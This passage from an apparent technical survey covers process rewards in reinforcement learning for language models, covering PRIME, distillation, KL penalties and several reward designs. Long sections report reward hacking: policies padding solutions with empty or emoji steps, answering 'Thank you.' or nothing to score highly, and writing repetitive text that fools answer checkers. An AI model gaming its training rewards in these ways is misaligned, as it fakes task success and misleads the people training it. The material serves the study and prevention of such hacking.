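In step 5, the token rewards of a solution add up to r_φ. The loss has the same form as for an ordinary PRM, but with the outcome reward as the label and σ(r_φ) as the score, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Minimizing this loss raises the total for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. It doesn't push the total to exactly 1 or 0, so even a well-trained π_φ isn't quite the π* of the derivation. At the start, π_φ and π_ref are identical and every token reward is zero, so the policy learns only from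 final answers until the reward model begins to learn.

For step 6, Cui and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem. If two of four solutions are correct, the outcome part of the advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for a correct one and −0.67 for a wrong one. The process part is the sum of the remaining token rewards, after subtracting from each the average reward per token in the other solutions. If the next 100 token rewards are each 0.002 above that average, they add 0.2. The researchers compute the two parts separately because mixing the raw rewards can make training numerically unstable.

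PRIME sets the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0 in all experiments. Its β of 0.05 therefore only scales the learned reward, and the policy's reward includes no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

#### Gains

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 230,000 worked solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in programming, after 240 training steps. REINFORCE weights each token by its return, and RLOO adds the leave-one-out baseline.

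| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

The gain appeared with all four algorithms, which is better evidence than a gain with one, but it wasn't uniform across benchmarks. GRPO with PRIME did worse than plain GRPO on one mathematics benchmark (34.9 against 37.5) and one programming benchmark (23.9 against 25.8). One of the seven benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the overall average by almost half a point.

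PRIME with RLOO needed 40% as many training steps as RLOO alone to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. However, each step takes more compute because the trainer has to run and update a second language model.

The final model, trained for 592 steps, averaged 43.9, or 15.1 points above the supervised model. The token rewards account for less than half of that gain. After 240 steps, outcome rewards alone had added 8.1 points and PRIME had added 12.2, a controlled difference of 4.1 points. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report averages on the five mathematics benchmarks of 48.9 for the final PRIME model and 48.8 for SimpleRL-Zero, which was also trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but differs from the PRIME model in more than its rewards.

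#### Ablations

In the most informative ablation, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM on 500,000 additional solutions from other models, then ran reinforcement learning with it frozen and with it updated online. They measured accuracy as how often a PRM scored a correct solution above a wrong one. The frozen PRM started with high accuracy but gradually lost it as the policy changed, while PRMs updated online became more accurate. Online updating also led to a better policy.

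A reward model that started as a plain copy of the supervised model produced a much better policy than the PRM specially trained on extra data, even when both were updated online. The researchers guess that a reward model trained only on the policy's own solutions suffers less from distribution shift.

Other choices mattered less. Replacing the fixed reference model with the policy's own probabilities from before the update gave similar training rewards. Updating the reward model before computing the token rewards, instead of after, made it more accurate at classifying whole solutions but hardly changed the policy's training reward, so this accuracy is apparently an imperfect guide to how useful the token rewards are.

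The researchers also tried replacing PPO's value model with the partial sums, using them as value predictions. This averaged 36.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 37.8 for REINFORCE with the same sums used as rewards. With no discounting, the two methods' advantages differ only by the whole-solution score r_φ(y), so this comparison mainly tests the effect of adding a learned outcome score to the real one.

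Training improved much faster when it started from the base model without supervised fine-tuning, but it stalled after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suspect it stalled because the solutions became less diverse.

### Step signals from the policy's own ratio

A trainer can also do without the reward model, because the policy and the reference model supply a log-ratio. In *PRL* (Process Reward Learning), Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) split the KL-regularized objective into intermediate steps and derive a process reward for each. They describe the result as essentially equivalent to maximizing the outcome reward with a KL penalty. They report gains in average accuracy and in the share of problems solved at least once in n attempts.

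The derivation is clearest in the rewritten version of the paper, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Each token's weight in the update is

GRPO advantage − β · (sum of ln(π/π_ref) over this token and all later ones).

Suppose a correct solution has a GRPO advantage of 1, β is 0.04, and its three steps have log-ratios of 5, 2 and 10 nats, as in the earlier PPO example. At the start of each step, the weights are

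- 1 − 0.04 × 17 = 0.32,
- 1 − 0.04 × 12 = 0.52,
- 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.60.

The outcome reward has become a process signal only in the sense that the weights differ between steps. The differences come entirely from how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and the calculation contains no information about which step was right. PPO gets the same kind of signal when the KL penalty is part of the reward.

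The signal depends on how the policy compares with the optimal policy π*. With an unnormalized reward, if the policy already equals π*, the final reward minus the remaining KL penalties equals V(h) for every continuation of h. No continuation is better than another, so the updates cancel on average. Until then, solutions that the policy writes too rarely compared with π* get more weight than those it writes too often.

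For GRPO, the rewritten paper adds this KL term after computing the advantage. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a problem the policy solves half the time but about 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. If the KL term were included in the reward before this division, it would count roughly five times as much on the harder problem. In the paper's main experiment with a large model, adding the term afterward raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, with less drift than putting the KL penalty in the loss.

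*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes its process signals from the policy itself. It compares these signals step by step across solutions to the same problem, and reports higher accuracy and training efficiency without a separate PRM.

### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. The on-policy version lets the student write the text and uses the teacher only to score it. The reward for each token is

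ln( π_teacher(aₜ | cₜ) / π(aₜ | cₜ) ).

Suppose a student gives 48 and 46 a probability of 0.5 each after "4 × 12 =", and the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The reward is ln(0.98/0.5) = +0.67 for writing 48 and ln(0.02/0.5) = −3.22 for writing 46. The student's average reward is −1.27, which is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This reward identifies the wrong token without requiring a known answer.

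The ratio can also miss an error carried forward from an earlier step. Once the student has incorrectly written 46, the teacher scores the next line with that number already in the text. It may well give "46 − 18 = 28" a high probability because the subtraction is correct, and the student then receives no penalty for that line.

Tang and Munos's imitation task is distillation of this kind. In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) combine such a signal with GRPO for questions that require several linked facts. They standardize each kind of reward separately within a group, give each stretch of text with similar values one shared credit, and divide by length so that longer texts don't accumulate more credit. They report a consistent gain over the corresponding GRPO baseline, both with this signal and with a learned PRM on mathematics. Their comparison tests this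 way of processing the signal, so it doesn't isolate the value of the teacher's scores.

### Penalty, learned reward or teacher

These methods all take the logarithm of a ratio of token probabilities, but the ratios have different effects. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.3, PRIME's reward model 0.6 and a teacher 0.9. The table shows the reward for writing that token, using a weight of 0.05 for each method.

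| Role of the log-ratio | Formula | Policy gives 0.5 | Policy gives 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | −β · ln(π / π_ref) | −0.026 | −0.049 |
| Learned reward | β · ln(π_φ / π_ref) | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| Pull towards a teacher | β · ln(π_teacher / π) | +0.029 | +0.006 |

The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The pull towards the teacher fades as the policy approaches the teacher, and changes sign if the policy overshoots. The learned reward does not change as the policy changes, so it keeps pushing the policy in the same direction until the trainer updates π_φ.

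Adding the first two rows gives β · ln(π_φ / π), which has the same form as the third row. With a KL penalty at the same β, PRIME would therefore use its reward model as a teacher, in addition to rewarding correct answers. The objective would discourage the policy from going far beyond the reward model's probabilities. With the KL coefficient at 0, it does not.

### Can such rewards be gamed?

Cui and colleagues claim that updating the reward model online fundamentally mitigates reward hacking. Exact log-ratio rewards would limit it even more, because their total depends only on the final answer. A policy couldn't gain anything from extra steps or impressive wording, and could exploit only the answer check.

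Learned log-ratios lack this protection. PRIME's frozen PRM used the same formula as the online PRMs, and the policy still over-optimized it. Zhang and colleagues also derived their labels from the regularized objective, and they saw signs of reward hacking when they chose among many of the DeepSeek model's solutions to MATH problems.

The form of the reward does limit how often the reference model's solutions can have high total rewards. For any π_φ, the average of exp(r_φ/β) over these solutions is exactly 1. At β = 0.05, at most one in about 22,000 of them can therefore have a total reward of 0.5 or more. But reinforcement learning searches for these rare solutions, and without a KL penalty the training objective does not penalize the policy for moving towards them.

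Padding is less of a problem with a log-probability ratio than with a PRM whose scores are all positive, because a token gets zero reward when π_φ and π_ref give it the same probability. PRIME's baseline weakens this protection. If the other solutions to a problem average −0.002 per token, 100 neutral tokens are each 0.002 above the baseline and together add 0.2 to the advantage of the tokens before them. This follows from the formula and isn't evidence that PRIME's policies actually padded their solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking with PRMs mainly to summing future step rewards, which PRIME also does.

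Distillation is harder to exploit in this way. At any point in the text, the average reward can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. However, the student inherits the teacher's mistakes, and the reward alone doesn't train it to surpass the teacher.

Online updating can correct a reward model that has started to favor wrong answers, since the answer check identifies them. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between updating the policy and the PRM, but learns the rewards from an expert's behavior. PRIME still labels solutions by their final answers. If the policy writes Solution B, it is labeled correct, and the next update of the reward model raises its total score even though it contains "4 × 12 = 46".

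## How do models exploit step rewards, and which reward designs prevent it?

Gao and colleagues rewarded a correct answer five times as much as a perfect step score, but their policy still learned to pad its solutions. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH's 5,000 test problems. One run used only the answer check, which they call the success reward. Other runs added an ORM's score at the end of the solution or a PRM's score at the end of each step. The table gives accuracy in percent. Clip and Delta are two repairs explained below. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one.

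| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Success reward only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Success + ORM | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Success + PRM, after 1 pass over the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Success + normalized PRM, after 2 passes | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Success + normalized PRM, after 5 passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Success + PRM with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Success + PRM with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
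| Success + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference, probably because it only predicts whether the answer is correct, which the answer check already establishes. The process reward model (PRM) lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model within one pass, even with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Solutions became much longer and had many more steps.

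### What the padded solutions looked like

In one sampled solution, the policy has to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". They contain no mathematics, but the PRM scores them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps are each a single word or an emoji and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for the whole solution is 146.42. A step can add at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

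The PRM's high scores aren't clearly mistakes. Gao and colleagues trained it on hard rollout labels, and a step like "Find known numbers" doesn't stop another model from reaching the correct answer. A human annotator wouldn't find an error in it either. The emoji steps get low scores, but those scores are positive, so they still add to the sum.

To confirm that the reward itself favored padding, the researchers took an ordinary solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and compared its return before and after each of three edits: adding empty steps such as "Step done." at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. With plain PRM scores, the empty steps and the repeated middle step both raised the return enormously.

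Two common defenses against long outputs also failed in some tests. With a fixed penalty for each step, the scores still favored all three kinds of padding if there was enough of it. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough.

### Five filler steps and three repairs

If a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, inserting five filler steps before the last one, each scored 0.9, raises the sum from 2.0 to 6.5. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the fillers would still add a net gain of 2.0. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because the fillers raise the average from 0.67 to 0.81.

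Gao and colleagues propose Clip and Delta, and Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. With pₖ as the PRM's score for step k and K as the number of steps, the rules are:

- Clip gives step k a reward of min(pₖ − η, 0), where η is a threshold.
- Delta gives step k a reward of pₖ − pₖ₊₁. The second-to-last step receives its full score, p_(K−1), and the last step receives 0.
- The minimum gives the whole solution the score of its worst step.

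| Rule | Original solution | With five fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Clip, η = 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three repairs remove the profit from these fillers, but each leaves something to exploit.

Under Clip, every step scored above 0.5 earns 0, so good steps and filler count the same. A policy can raise the total only by avoiding low scores. Correcting the step scored 0.3, replacing it with a vague one that scores 0.9, or leaving it out would each raise the total from −0.2 to 0. Only the reward for a correct answer distinguishes between these options. Clip does penalize padding that the PRM scores low, such as the emoji steps, and in the synthetic tests the return fell as the repetition grew longer.

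Delta's step rewards always add up to the first step's score, because the later scores cancel. However, Gao and colleagues prove that the return from each step is that step's own score plus the reward for the answer, except that the last step gets only the reward for the answer. In the example, Delta credits a filler with 0.9, the useful step before it with 0.8, and finishing the solution with nothing. Delta therefore stops earlier steps from collecting credit for later fillers, but the updates can still favor writing another high-scoring step over finishing. The reward for a correct answer counteracts this if the extra steps make a correct answer less likely, for instance by using up the length limit. Training with Delta was stable in the experiments, so this incentive seems to have been weak there.

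The researchers then used Clip and Delta together on six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, accuracy on MATH changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points with greedy decoding. With sampling, it rose for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Most of the individual gains are uncertain, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.7 points with 5,000 test problems. The consistent gains with sampling suggest a small real benefit, but Clip and Delta mainly prevent the collapse.

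### Potential-based shaping

Bonuses that distort behavior were a problem before language models. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a simulated bicycle rider that received a bonus for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away from it. The rider learned to ride in small circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

Their solution is to pay for moving towards the goal and charge the same amount for moving away. They assign a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, which here means the problem plus the text so far. The bonus for a step is

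γ · Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step).

The bonuses over a whole solution add up to −Φ(problem) when there is no discounting (γ = 1) and every finished solution has a potential of 0. This sum is the same for every solution to the problem, so the bonuses can't change which solution earns the most reward.

Suppose the potential is the PRM's score for the latest step, and is 0.5 before the first step. The three-step solution earns bonuses of +0.4, −0.1 and −0.8. With the five fillers, it earns +0.4, −0.1, +0.1, four zeros and −0.9. Both add up to −0.5. The first filler earns 0.1 because it scores higher than the step before it, but this makes the last bonus 0.1 lower.

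The theorem guarantees that adding such bonuses leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however bad the potential is. Conversely, it shows that any bonus that can't be written in this form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. The guarantee also holds for training with a KL penalty, because the same constant added to every solution's reward cancels out in the formula for the best policy π*.

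None of the three repairs meets the condition. Clip's total depends on how many low-scoring steps the policy writes, and the minimum depends on the worst step. Delta also uses differences, but it subtracts the next score from the current one, while shaping subtracts the previous score from the current one. With shaping, the bonuses from a step onwards add up to minus the potential of the text before that step, which the step can't change, whereas with Delta they add up to that step's own score.

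Rewarding each step for progress can come close to preventing exploitation. Suppose progress is the change in Q, the exact chance of success under some fixed policy. Over a whole solution, these changes add up to 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a constant, so adding them to the answer reward only gives the answer more weight. If Q is a learned estimate, the trainer would have to replace the last prediction with the result of the actual answer check. Otherwise, the policy could gain reward from endings whose chance of success is overestimated.

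Normalization can also break the guarantee, because subtracting an average from every step can reward padding again, as with PRIME's baseline. The bonuses in the example average about −0.17, so subtracting that average would add about 0.17 to every step.

Shaping bonuses, like exact log-ratio rewards, give credit earlier but can't make solution A in the pens problem worth more than solution B, whose two errors cancel. A reward meant to favor A has to change which solutions are best, and errors in the PRM can then also change the ranking in unwanted ways.

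### PURE

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, changes the objective to maximize the score of the worst step. People often score finished solutions the same way when they use a PRM to choose among them. In a blog post about the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they preferred the minimum to the product because a product shrinks towards 0 in long solutions and can't handle negative scores.

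If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w has a return equal to that score, and every later step has a return of 0. This makes most sense when bad steps have negative scores, as they do in the paper's example, because the worst step and the steps that led to it then become less probable, while the steps after it receive no penalty. The example solution begins with three steps of general thinking that score well, followed by six steps that attempt the calculation, some of them wrong. If the return is instead a plain sum of scores, training strongly raises the probability of the thinking steps and lowers that of the incorrect solution steps, so the policy learns to think without solving anything.

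To use existing software, which adds up rewards, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight,

exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps),

and then sums the results. A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the solution with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a total of 0.305, and the five fillers raise it only to 0.312. The protection isn't complete, because a hundred fillers would raise it to 0.42.

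#### Training with the PRM alone

The researchers trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used about 8,000 MATH problems for reinforcement learning, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. When they assigned credit by summing step rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before reinforcement learning. When they used the minimum step reward instead, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. Since they changed only the way of assigning credit, this is strong evidence that summing makes hacking much worse.

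But using the minimum only delayed the problem. At training step 270, answer accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising, and something similar happened in every run that used only PRM rewards. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A PRM of this kind scores each step from the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows. Because the response has no other steps, that score is also the minimum.

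Others have found the same behavior. When Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM trained on human labels as the reward, the policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. With their unsupervised PRM, reward hacking began much later, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained only on PRM rewards reached scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The policies wrote elaborate but flawed solutions for one PRM, and almost nothing for another that scored solutions by their worst step.

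With one choice of baseline, PURE also trained the policy to write solutions as a single long step, which left the PRM with no intermediate steps to score. This baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions at every step, so a solution with more steps lost more reward. Subtracting a baseline at each token instead avoided the problem.

#### Checking a tenth of the answers

Cheng and colleagues then gave the trainer the correct answers to a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and added a reward of 1 for each of those answered correctly. This prevented the late collapse, probably because a problem's text doesn't indicate whether the trainer has the answer, so a policy that stops solving problems loses reward on all 800.

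The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The PRM columns use the minimum.

| Base model | Untrained | All answers checked, no PRM | PRM only | PRM + a tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination scored highest for all three models. However, each score comes from the run's best saved checkpoint, which hides later collapses and makes every method look better than it would with a stopping rule fixed in advance. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat answer checks alone by 5 points, but 4.5 of those came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60%. The results support the claim that a few answer checks keep the policy attempting to solve problems more strongly than they support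 the size of the accuracy gain.

Answer checks can fail too. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates, at step 365. The PRM's training data didn't include such repetition, and the PRM didn't penalize it. The researchers tried giving these solutions no reward, but the policy switched to kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

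They also suggest using PRMs that write out an assessment and regularly retraining the PRM on the policy's new solutions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* takes a related approach, training a generator to write errors that the PRM misses and the PRM to detect them. It reports solver accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the strongest PRM baseline. Solver accuracy doesn't directly measure resistance to hacking, and a PRM that catches more errors may still give high scores to filler, which contains no errors.

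### Phasing out the step reward

Another option is to stop using step rewards before the policy exploits them too heavily. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this on agents that edit movie trailers. The agents inspect film material with software tools over many turns and then submit an edit. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks, and another language model scored each turn.

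One run kept the process reward's weight at 0.5 throughout, while another lowered it from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. Scores range from 0 to 1, and "cut off" is the share of attempts that ran out of their budget.

| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest task type | Tool calls per attempt | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
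| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at more images and reasoned at greater length, both of which its judge rewarded, but it often submitted nothing. The same behavior had been useful early in training, and decaying the weight kept much of this benefit, mostly on the longest task type. The other three task types together scored about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

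The fixed-weight result also complicates the claim by Cheng and colleagues that summing future step rewards is the main cause of hacking. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn and added the result to the outcome advantage, so no turn received credit for the scores of later turns. The agent still learned to overdo what its judge scored highly. Delta also credits each step with its own score plus the outcome, so it may have the same problem on long tasks.

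Decaying the step reward's weight doesn't prevent exploitation until the weight reaches zero, and some of the learned behavior remains afterwards. The final agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes. The researchers also chose the decay period after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a new task might need a different schedule. On the longest task type, the outcome score comes entirely from a language model judge, so an agent trained on that score alone could still exploit it.

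### Using step rewards only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* chooses between the two rewards for each problem instead of switching over time. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. If some are correct and some are wrong, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO with only the answer check. If all eight are wrong, the answer check gives GRPO no training signal, so the trainer uses PRM scores instead. If all eight are correct, it uses neither.

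The gate keeps the PRM from overriding the answer check, but it leaves the PRM in use on many problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got every sampled solution wrong on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training, and still did on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

The table shows this model's reported accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks. The product version multiplies the PRM's step scores and uses the result as one reward for the whole solution.

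| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer check only | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, with gate | 26.7 |
| *VeriGate* without gate | 21.7 |
| *VeriGate* without summing later steps | 25.3 |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8 |

Most of the protection comes from the gate. Adding it to the product version raised accuracy by almost 17 points, and giving credit step by step added another point. The paper's headline gain of about 20% over GRPO is an average of relative gains and is largely due to an 84% gain on one benchmark. The average gain is 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

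A policy can adapt strongly to the PRM used in training. In a separate test on hard problems, policies trained on the product scored 0.51 on average with that PRM but only 0.03 with a different one. Policies trained with *VeriGate* scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both kinds of policy got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so the higher score on the training PRM didn't reflect better answers.

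*VeriGate* can still reward padding when every solution in a group is wrong. It adds up the scores of a step and all later ones, then compares these sums across the group. Suppose a group consists of the three-step solution from earlier and its padded version, both with wrong answers. The first step scores 0.9 in each, but its advantage is −0.39 in the short solution and +1.81 in the padded one. Three of the five filler steps also have positive advantages. *VeriGate* proves that shifting or rescaling all the sums for a problem equally doesn't change the advantages, but padding raises the sums only in the solutions that contain it. Because the PRM is off whenever a group contains a correct answer, a policy can't use padding to avoid a correct answer it has already found, but it could still learn to pad on problems it can't solve.

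### Attention-weighted scores

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, combine the scores into one reward for the whole solution, but with weights that depend on the steps. They first add a bonus for early positions to each score:

Qᵢ = pᵢ + 1/√(i + 1), counting steps from i = 0.

Each step i then gets a weighted average of all the scores, with step j weighted in proportion to exp(QᵢQⱼ/T). The final reward is the mean of these averages divided by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e ≈ 2.718. This division lowers the reward for long solutions. Li and colleagues set T to 0.3 and combined this reward with rewards for a correct answer and the right format in a 3:4:1 ratio.

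For the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the reward is 0.50. With the five fillers added it is 0.37, so padding lowers the reward. In practice, the trained models wrote short solutions. One of them, trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 36.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, up from 28.7%, while its average response shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. The benchmark is small, so the gain amounts to two or three more correct answers. In training curves for another model, the attention weights also did better than the minimum, mean or maximum.

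The formula's exponential weights favor steps with high scores, so a bad step hardly affects the reward. This is almost the opposite of taking the minimum score. If the third step scored 0.9 instead of 0.3, the reward would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the policy gains little reward by correcting an error late in a solution.

The other weakness is that solutions with fewer steps get higher rewards. A one-step solution whose step is scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the three-step solution. A policy could therefore raise its reward by writing the same text without step breaks. This hasn't been shown to happen with *Step-GRPO*, but Gadetsky and colleagues saw it with one version of their unsupervised PRM. The policy stopped giving empty responses and instead wrote the whole solution as one long step.

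## How strong should the KL penalty be, and can it be dropped?

Published values of β range from 0.2 to 0 and have mostly fallen over time. The early PPO experiments on mathematics used values between 0.01 and 0.2, and GRPO's original setting was 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with GRPO, used 0.001. *Through the Valley* (2025), on training small models to write long chains of thought, used 0.0001.

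Two papers from March 2025 removed the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) presents an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduces a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed DAPO in dropping the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) also set β to 0 while using process supervision to train models that reason with tools.

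| Recipe | Algorithm | Reward | Reference model | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | PPO | PRM scores combined into one | Supervised model | 0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | PPO | PRM score per step, plus answer check | Starting model | 0.1 |
| Luong and colleagues, ordinary language | PPO | Answer check | Initial policy | 0.05 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | PPO | PRM score per step | Supervised model | 0.04 |
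| Original GRPO setting | GRPO | Learned reward model | Supervised model | 0.04 |
| Luong and colleagues, programs | PPO | Answer check | Initial policy | 0.01 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | GRPO | Rule-based checks | Latest policy, every 400 steps | 0.001 |
| *Through the Valley* | GRPO | Answer check | Starting model | 0.0001 |
| *DAPO*, *UloRL* | GRPO variants | Answer check | None | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Dr. GRPO | Answer check | None | 0 |
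| *DeepTool* | GRPO | Process supervision | None | 0 |

### The same β in different recipes

These values can't be compared directly, because in PPO β matters only relative to the size of the reward. Pan and colleagues used a β of 0.2, five times the value in *Math-Shepherd*, but the practical difference was probably much larger. They clipped rewards at 0.7 and gave one per solution, so the largest possible reward offsets 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 nats of drift. A six-step solution in *Math-Shepherd* can earn up to 6, which offsets 6 / 0.04 = 150 nats.

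GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a reward of 5 for a correct answer gives the same advantages as a reward of 1. The balance between the reward and the KL penalty depends on how hard the problem is. In a large group, a correct solution has an advantage of 1 if half the attempts succeed, but about 10 if only 1% do, so the same β is about ten times weaker relative to that advantage.

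It also matters whether the penalty is in the reward, as in PPO, or in the loss, as in GRPO. According to a derivation in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GRPO's usual estimator, k3, in effect adds β · (π_ref/π − 1) to a token's advantage. The table compares this with the penalty PPO applies to the token itself.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | PPO, k1 in the reward | GRPO, k3 in the loss |
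|---|---|---|
| 100 times | −4.6β | −0.99β |
| Twice | −0.69β | −0.5β |
| Half | +0.69β | +β |
| One hundredth | +4.6β | +99β |

When the policy gives a sampled token a higher probability than the reference model does, the KL penalty pushes that probability back down. In GRPO this push never exceeds β, while in PPO it keeps growing as the gap widens. GRPO pushes much harder than PPO to raise the probability of tokens that the policy has made very unlikely, but the policy rarely samples those tokens.

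### Removing the penalty from ReFT

Luong and colleagues tested the effect of removing the KL penalty in ReFT. They trained CodeLLAMA-7B to solve GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs, and it reached 75.3% accuracy. When they set the penalty coefficient β to 0, the policy collapsed and accuracy fell to 0%. Removing the partial reward for numeric answers lowered accuracy only to 74.4%. In the normal run, the KL divergence was very large at first and then stayed between 0 and 10.

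ReFT's reward came from a program that checks answers, so the result conflicts with the idea that such a reward makes the penalty unnecessary. But Luong and colleagues report this ablation for only one model and dataset, and their training differed in important ways from later recipes. For example, they made 300 passes over about 7,400 questions, whereas DeepSeek made only 1.6 passes over the data for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its model trained without supervised fine-tuning.

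The policy in ReFT also shared most of its parameters with the value model, and the value loss had five times the weight of the policy loss. Poor value predictions could therefore have disturbed the policy directly. ReFT tested a separate value model only with the KL penalty, and that setup scored 75.2%.

### The case for dropping it

Liu and colleagues give the clearest argument for dropping the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only while the policy's outputs resemble the text that the reward model was trained on, but a program that compares final answers stays accurate however far the policy drifts. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to store the reference model and run it on every solution.

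Zhao, Chen and colleagues extend the argument to rewards for short solutions, since a program can count tokens as reliably as it can check answers. They removed the KL penalty and GRPO's normalization, and rewarded only correct solutions below a length limit. The update then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own rewarded solutions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%, while average solution length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. The combined changes didn't reduce average accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

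A reliable check can still reward the wrong thing. Luong and colleagues give an example from a multiple-choice dataset, where the policy had to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. It incorrectly calculated 172, but then chose the correct option, C (198), and received the full reward. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the policy exploited a length reward by adding extra pairs of thinking and answer tags. Neither reward came from a learned model, so staying close to familiar text would not have made either one more accurate.

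The other argument concerns long chains of thought. *DAPO* states that a policy learning to write them can diverge far from its starting model, and that restricting this divergence is unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that PPO's penalty accumulates over tokens and may keep responses from getting longer.

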